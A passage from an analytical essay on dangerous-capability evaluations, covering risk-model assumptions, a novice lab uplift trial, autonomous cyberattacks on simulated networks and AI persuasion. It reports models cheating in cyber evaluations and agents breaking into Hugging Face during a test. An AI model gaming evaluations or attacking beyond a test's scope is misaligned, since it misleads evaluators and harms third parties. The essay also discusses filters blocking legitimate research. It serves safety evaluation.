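The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that only one path leads to the harm, and that the actor stays the same. Each assumption can be wrong, sometimes by enough to change the conclusion.

Steps are independent if success at one does not change the chance of success at another. Suppose that 100 groups attempt the harm without AI, and that 20 of them can do step 3 and 10 can do step 5. If the steps are independent, about two groups can do both. But if both steps draw on the same skill, all 10 groups that can do step 5 might also be able to do step 3. The overall chance would then be about 5%, five times the original estimate. If no group could do both, the overall chance would be zero, even though the success rate at each step would be the same.

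Multiplying the probabilities of the steps still gives the right answer if each one is the chance of success among those who completed the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask experts for these estimates. A benchmark that tests one skill in isolation does not provide them.

AI capabilities also tend to improve together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call the independence assumption "rarely justified" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. A model that is useful for writing malware, for instance, is probably also useful for evading detection. In the illustrative example, one new model might therefore raise the overall chance from 1% to 33%, with no intermediate model in which researchers could have seen the risk rising. Researchers could estimate how every pair of steps is related, but five steps have 10 pairs and ten steps have 45, and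 there is little data on any of them.

Assuming a single path can understate the risk, because attackers can choose another. If two paths are independent and an attacker can try both, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂). Adding a path with a 10% chance of success to the original 1% path gives about 11%, so an evaluator who studied only the original path would miss nearly all the risk. Risk models can include a "leak" term to allow for paths that nobody has described. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity.

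They also have to choose which scenarios to model. Their example categories of attacker, target and method give 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past incidents, plausibility and the ways AI could help. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks, but think the bias may be acceptable for forecasts of the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the total.

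The fixed actor is the least realistic assumption. An expert team might already have an 80% chance of completing step 3. Its overall chance without AI would be 4%, and help with step 5 alone would raise this to 33%. The team would supply one half of the hazardous combination and the model the other, so a test designed around novices could miss it.

Actors can also retry steps that fail. With ten independent attempts at each hard step, the chance of completing step 3 rises from 20% to 89%, and step 5 from 10% to 65%. The overall chance becomes about 30%, almost as high as when AI greatly improves both skills. This assumes that failed attempts use few resources and do not alert anyone, which is often false. But an AI system that reduced the resources needed for repeated attempts could be dangerous even if it were no better than a person at any step.

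The number of groups that attempt the harm may also change. If ten groups try with a 1% chance each, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI raises the chance to 33% and the better odds attract 20 more groups, the expected number is almost 10. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately, but do not model how it relates to the chance of success.

Defenders can move the figures in the other direction by fixing weaknesses or changing their procedures. Jackson and colleagues point out that both sides adapt during attacks as well as over months and years, whereas most risk models describe one attack against one set of defences. Models that include these reactions need many more estimates, which may be too uncertain to improve the result. Frequent updates are simpler, but the workshop participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

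### Do developers explain their conclusions?

These difficulties make it important for developers to explain how they get from a test score to a judgement about risk. In 2025, critics argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely did so. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, but did not explain why it still placed the model below its High threshold. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently get users through the key bottlenecks, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its threshold for biological weapons, but did not explain how it had decided this.

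The critics also thought developers were underestimating their models by testing them badly. On one test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 from single attempts. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

The Frontier Model Forum's own guidance supports much of this criticism. It advises developers to tie results to specific threat models and to give clear reasons for their conclusions about risk. It also explains that they can use expert performance as a threshold. If a novice with the model does much worse than an expert, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. A developer can't make this argument for a model that matches the experts, and so needs another reason to call it safe, such as a later step that the model can't help with.

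The Forum also offers the partial defence that researchers have no agreed method for turning even a realistic simulation into an estimate of real-world risk, so developers have to rely heavily on expert judgement. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. Security is a good reason to keep some details private, but a company can still say which kinds of result would change its mind.

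Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats, but it published no results. In its current framework, it promises a report with each major release covering the results, the reasons for the risk rating, comparisons with human experts where relevant, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Meta had said in its first framework that fixed numerical thresholds were not yet possible. The 75% rule for simple cyber challenges is a small but definite change, because outsiders can compare a published score with it. When a result is ambiguous, a developer can also apply stronger safeguards, as OpenAI has sometimes done, rather than argue that the result is reassuring. It still has to justify any conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

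These reports still have no standard format. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues thought better reporting standards would be a useful near-term improvement. They also regarded benchmarks mainly as evidence that a capability exists, which doesn't establish how likely people are to use it or how much harm they would do with it.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to estimate how much a given test result would raise the risk of a bioterrorist attack. It starts with a hypothetical result, such as a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then estimates the added risk from historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. The answer depends on uncertain assumptions about how many people would attempt an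 attack and what else would stop them, but Righetti states these assumptions, so critics can challenge each one.

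## Biology and laboratory know-how: is the combination the hazard?

Most biological thresholds concern AI help for people with limited scientific training. The underlying threat model combines written knowledge of how to make a pathogen with the practical laboratory skill to make it.

### Why threat models pair knowledge with skill

Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Amateurs' failure to do so is usually explained by their lack of tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, warns that having the genetic material is a long way from having a working virus. Experiments often fail, and textbooks rarely explain why a particular one failed or how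 to fix the next.

On this view, the danger is a model that can coach a beginner through failed experiments.

"Know-how" covers skills of very different difficulty. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a long procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Part of their evidence is that high-school students take part in genetic-engineering competitions, but those students usually have teachers, and an attacker working alone might not.

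### What the written tests measure

The cheapest tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Some cover textbook knowledge of hazardous biology. Others test whether a model can find errors that the test's makers inserted into published procedures, which is an odd measure of danger because an attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, found that such sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, considers a low score on them good evidence that a model adds little risk, but finds a high score ambiguous. Models now get high scores on nearly all of them.

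Troubleshooting tests come closer to practical skill. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Its makers wrote the questions so that nobody could find the answers online. Leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. Hindustan Times reports that novices using AI models scored 28%, and that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

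Novices with a model did slightly better than the experts, but about half as well as the best models did alone. Some of that gap may be because the novices had older models. The rest suggests that people fail to use much of a model's ability when they have to decide what to ask it and which answers to believe. The test also gives the model a clear description of the problem, written by an expert, which a beginner may not be able to produce.

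Developers also run trials in which people write a plan for a biological attack with or without a model, and experts grade the plans. Epoch AI complained that it could not interpret Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported a baseline score of 25% for people using only the internet and set one of its thresholds for significant additional risk at five times the baseline, which would be 125%. It did not explain how the scale worked.

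More broadly, Epoch AI argued that none of these tests properly covered the two obstacles sceptics stress most, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. It thought answering the sceptics would probably require trials in a real laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

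Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials but no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and what to use. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

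| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference, but nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If we take the internet group's 6.6% as exact, the true rate with a model could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. At the top of that range, the increase would exceed the 10 percentage points that Righetti used as a hypothetical effect to estimate the added risk of bioterrorism.

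The trial was this imprecise because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They also asked an outside panel of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for predictions. The panel predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. At the completion rate that Hong and colleagues observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from about 7% to 12% of participants.

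The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they added after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that using an AI model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but from their statistical model they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. This progress would matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

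The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it relies on technique that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. That supports Jia and colleagues' claim that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills quickly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

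### Was manual skill the bottleneck?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND in late 2026, found that the knowledge the models supplied was often wrong, so the novices' lack of laboratory skill may not be the only explanation for the result. They looked at one task that began with a choice people could make entirely at a computer. The original data suggested that laboratory skill was the problem, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

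The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count. The 41% probably overestimates the rate for the whole group, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, about half of those who requested materials failed because they used the wrong materials or method, before manual skill could affect the outcome.

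Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the models' answers, and the main lesson of the 2025 trial was that good test answers do not reliably lead to success in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

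One reason is that such trials take a long time. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that it took a four-person team over a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used set of written biology questions. He suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model.

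He also says it is not yet clear whether such trials overstate or understate the real danger. The organisers provided the laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to join the tasks into one project, so success was easier than it would be for an attacker. But participants could not study at home, and many used the models poorly. About 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work.

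The trial therefore addresses part of Epoch AI's criticism by testing hands-on skill, but access to a laboratory remains untested. Anthropic has since responded to the complaint about secrecy by committing to publish regular Risk Reports on its reasoning, with some redactions, and to seek outside review of them.

### Why developers took precautions anyway

Anthropic applied its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began, although it had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and called the step precautionary and provisional. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out such help.

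These decisions are compatible with the trial's results because they depend on a different standard of proof. Hong and colleagues measured the average effect on a group of novices and found no clear improvement in completing the sequence. A developer deciding whether to release a model without safeguards needs good evidence that the effect is small, even for unusually capable or persistent users. The trial doesn't provide that evidence, because it cannot exclude a rise from 7% to 17%. The potential harms are also very unequal, since an unnecessary filter inconveniences biologists until the developer removes it, while a missing one could contribute to an epidemic. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion before the trial. It thought the tests were weak evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons, but considered Anthropic's decision largely justified.

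Another reason for precaution is that safeguards take months to develop. A company that waited for a trial to show danger would have to build them while people were already using the model. The METR author makes this argument even though his own trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

Developers can still be too cautious, because filters that block dangerous questions also block legitimate research. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes.

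The developers' thresholds also separate novices seeking known weapons from experts seeking new ones. Anthropic drew this distinction in the April 2026 version of its policy, and OpenAI drew much the same one between its High and Critical thresholds of April 2025.

| Threshold | Who or what the model helps | Feared outcome | Developer's planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls, monitoring for misuse, security against theft |
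| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | More frequent attacks with known agents | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to governments |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or laboratory equipment running without people | Millions of deaths from a new agent, or automated production of a known one | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

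Anthropic has since revised the threshold for novel weapons, a change listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August.

The 2025 trial bears directly only on the thresholds for novices, since an expert already has the laboratory skill.

### What the pairing leaves out

The cases developers have reported also involve skilled people. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked activity that could have supported biological weapons development. All the people involved were working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic could not establish that they intended harm, and it sees only its own users, so the cases are weak evidence of how common such misuse is. But they show that tests with novices leave out a group that already asks these models for help.

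Anthropic had applied lighter rules to this kind of work on models such as Claude Opus 4, because it judged them unable to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic says this is no longer true of its newer models. The effect on experts in a laboratory will be hard to measure. METR's author points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success in original research is harder to define, and that such studies need closer oversight.

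Laboratory automation could also weaken the pairing by making the user's manual skill less important. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model connected to equipment that completes the whole process without human help. In a much more limited experiment, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a simple laboratory procedure over several rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their results to models combined with laboratory automation tools.

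Specialised biological models, trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, are a separate problem. Epoch AI suggests that chatbots mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while biological design tools might have more effect on how bad the worst attack could be. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria.

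The novelty of those viruses is disputed. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the work to training a chatbot on many copies of a famous poem, prompting it with the opening line, and then claiming it can write poetry. On that reading, the model mostly reproduced a virus from its training data. If specialised models become able to design something new, tests of whether a chatbot can coach a novice will not detect that ability. A fairly small model can be enough for this kind of work, and its makers may be university researchers whom no frontier safety framework covers.

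## Cyber skill and autonomy: is the combination the hazard?

A model with access to a computer can carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas a chatbot can only coach a person through laboratory work. Threat models for cyberattacks therefore pair technical skill with autonomy. This pair is easier to test than the one in biology because evaluators can have a model attempt an entire attack on a simulated company network.

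### Finding a flaw and finishing an attack

Finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it is difficult but narrow work, because the attacker studies one piece of software. Attacking an organisation involves dozens of smaller tasks on many machines. The attacker has to keep track of what has worked, decide what to try next and recover from mistakes, sometimes over days or weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities separately. Its capture-the-flag challenges require a model to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data, while its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, require a model to work through a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, notes that even the expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation.

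At the start of 2026, models seemed to have much more cyber skill than autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they could help at several stages of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, AI agents (models that act through software tools) issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. Most of these are failures to manage a long task rather than gaps in cyber knowledge.

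A model with skill but little autonomy needs a person to supervise each attack, so the number of attacks depends on how many capable people have time to do this. An autonomous model with little skill keeps working but gets stuck at the first serious obstacle. A model with both could let a beginner launch an attack with a one-sentence request, or let an expert group run many at once. It could also start an attack on its own, without a malicious user.

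RAND has compared people using chatbots with agents working almost alone. In its earlier study, participants had eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025, but the chatbots gave them no statistically significant uplift, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, following simple instructions that contained no real cyber knowledge. Running the models on all the challenges cost less than $20.

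These results fit the idea that autonomy was what had been missing, but the 2026 models were probably also more skilled. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people the newer models only as chatbots.

### Reliability over 32 steps

Long attacks are hard to complete because small chances of failure accumulate. If an attack has 32 independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing it is *p*³². A model that is 95% reliable at each step finishes about 19% of the time, rising to about 52% at 98% reliability and about 72% at 99%.

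A test of a single step would need nearly 300 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 95% reliability from 99%, even though the more reliable model would complete almost four times as many attacks.

A model that notices a failed step can try it again. The table gives the chance of finishing all 32 steps under three assumptions about retries.

| Success rate at each step | No retries | One retry after half of failures | One retry after every failure |
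|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 16% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 43% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | Over 99% |

Technical skill raises a model's success rate at each step, while much of autonomy is noticing and correcting failures. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps on the first try, always catches its mistakes and retries once does as well as one that succeeds at 99% but never catches its mistakes. This assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first, which is wrong if the model doesn't know how to do the step.

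### The UK's simulated network attack

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model has to explore it, take it over and extract sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. In the main tests, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

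| Model | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | No complete runs, 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs complete |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 runs complete, 17 steps on average |

Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, was the first to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The rise could be chance, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports better evidence of progress. The newer version was the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", and did so in 3 of 10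 attempts. That range focuses on industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in its ordinary IT sections.

Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, found it well behind the leading American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 still completed one run. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the model for anyone to download.

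Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but completed no runs. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended a run, that average would imply about 95% reliability per step and about two complete runs in ten. With so few runs, completing none could be bad luck, but it is more likely that a few hard steps stop most attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that one can't tell from such a record whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

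Comparing the range with narrower tests helps separate cyber skill from autonomy. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" challenges, about the same as Opus 4.6 and other leading models. It got much further than Opus 4.6 on the range. This is only moderate evidence that autonomy made the difference, because the apprentice challenges may be too easy to distinguish the best models.

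The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in 41 tests of writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the network attack once, so attacking a weakly defended network apparently doesn't require the most advanced exploits. An evaluator who tested only exploit writing would have underestimated the danger to such networks.

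The two abilities are also improving at similar speeds. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time human experts need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of isolated cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, which cover a broader set of skills. A developer may therefore have little time between a model that has one of the abilities and a model that has both.

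An attacker also doesn't need a high success rate if attempts are cheap. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If a model that succeeds 30% of the time cost the same, five independent attempts would cost about $425 and have an 83% chance of at least one success. Attempts may not have to start from the beginning, since Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made on a target.

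### What an undefended network leaves out

AISI's ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but does not claim that it could succeed against well-defended ones.

Defenders make each step harder, and they can also end the attack before it finishes. Suppose a model performs all 32 steps perfectly, but each step has a 3% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. The model would finish only 38% of the time, or 3% of the time if the chance per step were 10%. Retrying a failed step helps a lot in an undefended network, but in a defended one it also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

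Current models may have improved least at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for attack skills, compared OpenAI's Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks (up from 94%) and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws (up from 85%). In evasion, it was 52% (up from 51%).

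Researchers have begun to add defences to their ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) placed AI defenders in simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines and measured how they affected an AI attacker in sessions of up to an hour. A small model designed for embedded devices blocked the same share of the attacker's goals as Claude Opus 4.6, so effective defence may not require the most capable model. However, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that leading AI systems could sometimes adapt their attacks to get past security software on the target machines.

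Real systems provide some evidence too. AISI's engineers used several models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. For less than £150, one model found a five-step route from an ordinary user's account to other users' data. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. However, nobody was trying to stop the model. OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

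A completed run may also overstate a model's ability if the model took a shortcut. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model reached its goal as well as whether it did.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber thresholds combine skill with autonomy, although the company kept long-range autonomy as a research category in 2025. Its April 2025 framework rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. The model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

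OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and gave later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same rating. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, about seven months after the first High designation. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

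- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. "Hardened" systems have strong protections against attack.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Most of the published evidence concerns the condition about finding flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that browsers use to run web pages' code. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, because Astra could have seen those flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again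 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra spend long periods trying to attack widely used products. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours, although the experts later found that the version it attacked lacked some of the defences in the released product. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

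These demonstrate skill combined with autonomy well, because each required many hours of research without human guidance, but they do not show Astra taking over a defended organisation. The closest published evidence for that comes from Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, in which a model must plan an operation and recover from setbacks. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

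Irregular also reported evidence against the Critical designation. Of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For one of Astra's successful attacks, on part of a browser, the testers had switched off a protection that a real attacker would also have had to defeat.

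The results of the two sets of tests may differ because of their setups. OpenAI gave Astra web access, the targets' source code and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI is withholding the names and settings of the products it tested until their makers can fix the flaws, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how well protected the products were. The condition also requires success against "many" systems, but OpenAI describes its own expert-led tests on only one browser and one operating system.

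OpenAI's conclusion is therefore a reasonable judgement, but it does not follow directly from a score. As in biology, this caution has a downside. OpenAI at first restricted its most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers, and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

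### How strong is the case?

Of the three pairs, cyber skill with autonomy has the strongest evidence of danger. Several models have completed a long attack from an initial foothold to the final goal, and the same models can find serious flaws in real products. In the laboratory trial with novices, by contrast, AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The danger from persuasive models depends heavily on whether they have an audience, which the models don't supply themselves.

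Results from defended networks could still weaken the case. AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If models keep improving on undefended ranges but almost never complete the defended ones, the combination would threaten neglected networks much more than well-run networks. The case would also be weaker if the models helped defenders as much as attackers. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack skills alone don't measure the help to defenders, and OpenAI had Astra write repairs for the flaws it found.

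The pairing may also be too narrow. OpenAI's threat model includes a catastrophic scenario in which an exploit spreads by itself between computers running the same widely used software. Once someone has written the exploit, it can spread without an autonomous model. Skilled attackers could use a model to find the flaw and do the rest themselves, so a highly skilled model could be dangerous even if it did poorly on tests of long attacks.

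The size of the harm is the least tested part of the threat model. OpenAI's other scenarios are the disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Those consequences could fall well short of its severity threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. A test on a simulated company of 20 machines can show that a model can finish an attack, but the damage from a real attack depends on how many organisations share the same weakness, how quickly they notice the attack and whether they can restore their systems.

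## Persuasion and targeting: is the combination the hazard?

Evaluators can test a cyberattack on a simulated network, but they have to test persuasion on people. The threat model combines skill at arguing with knowledge of the person being persuaded. Political campaigns already try to match messages to individuals, a practice called microtargeting. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain that three things have limited microtargeting: the work of profiling people, the work of writing a message for each of them, and the lack of dialogue. A language model could remove these limits because it can infer personal traits from what people post or like online, write a different argument for each person, and answer their objections.

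A model would save a lot of labour because it can hold many conversations at once, while one person would need about 112 working years to hold a million 14-minute conversations. Whether persuasion combined with targeting belongs on a short list of combinations to test is unsettled. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, then brought manipulation back in 2026 in its legal compliance document.

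### Skill, tailoring and reach

Discussions of AI persuasion often run together three things that researchers can measure separately:

- Skill is how far a message or conversation moves the average person who takes part.
- Tailoring is the extra movement that comes from fitting the words to what the persuader knows about that person.
- Reach is how many people take part, and for how long.

The average change of opinion in a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on those people, including any gain from tailoring the message to them. "Targeting" can mean either this tailoring or using personal data to choose whom to contact, which affects reach. Experiments that randomly assign people to a tailored or an untailored message can measure only the gain from tailoring.

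### A debate with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues ran 600 short online debates with 900 Americans on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after debating.

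People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without those details (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than human opponents, and having the details did not clearly make human opponents more persuasive.

Testing whether the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 debates on each side of the comparison, the experiment could not rule out either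 no effect or a more than twofold increase in the odds.

### A much larger test

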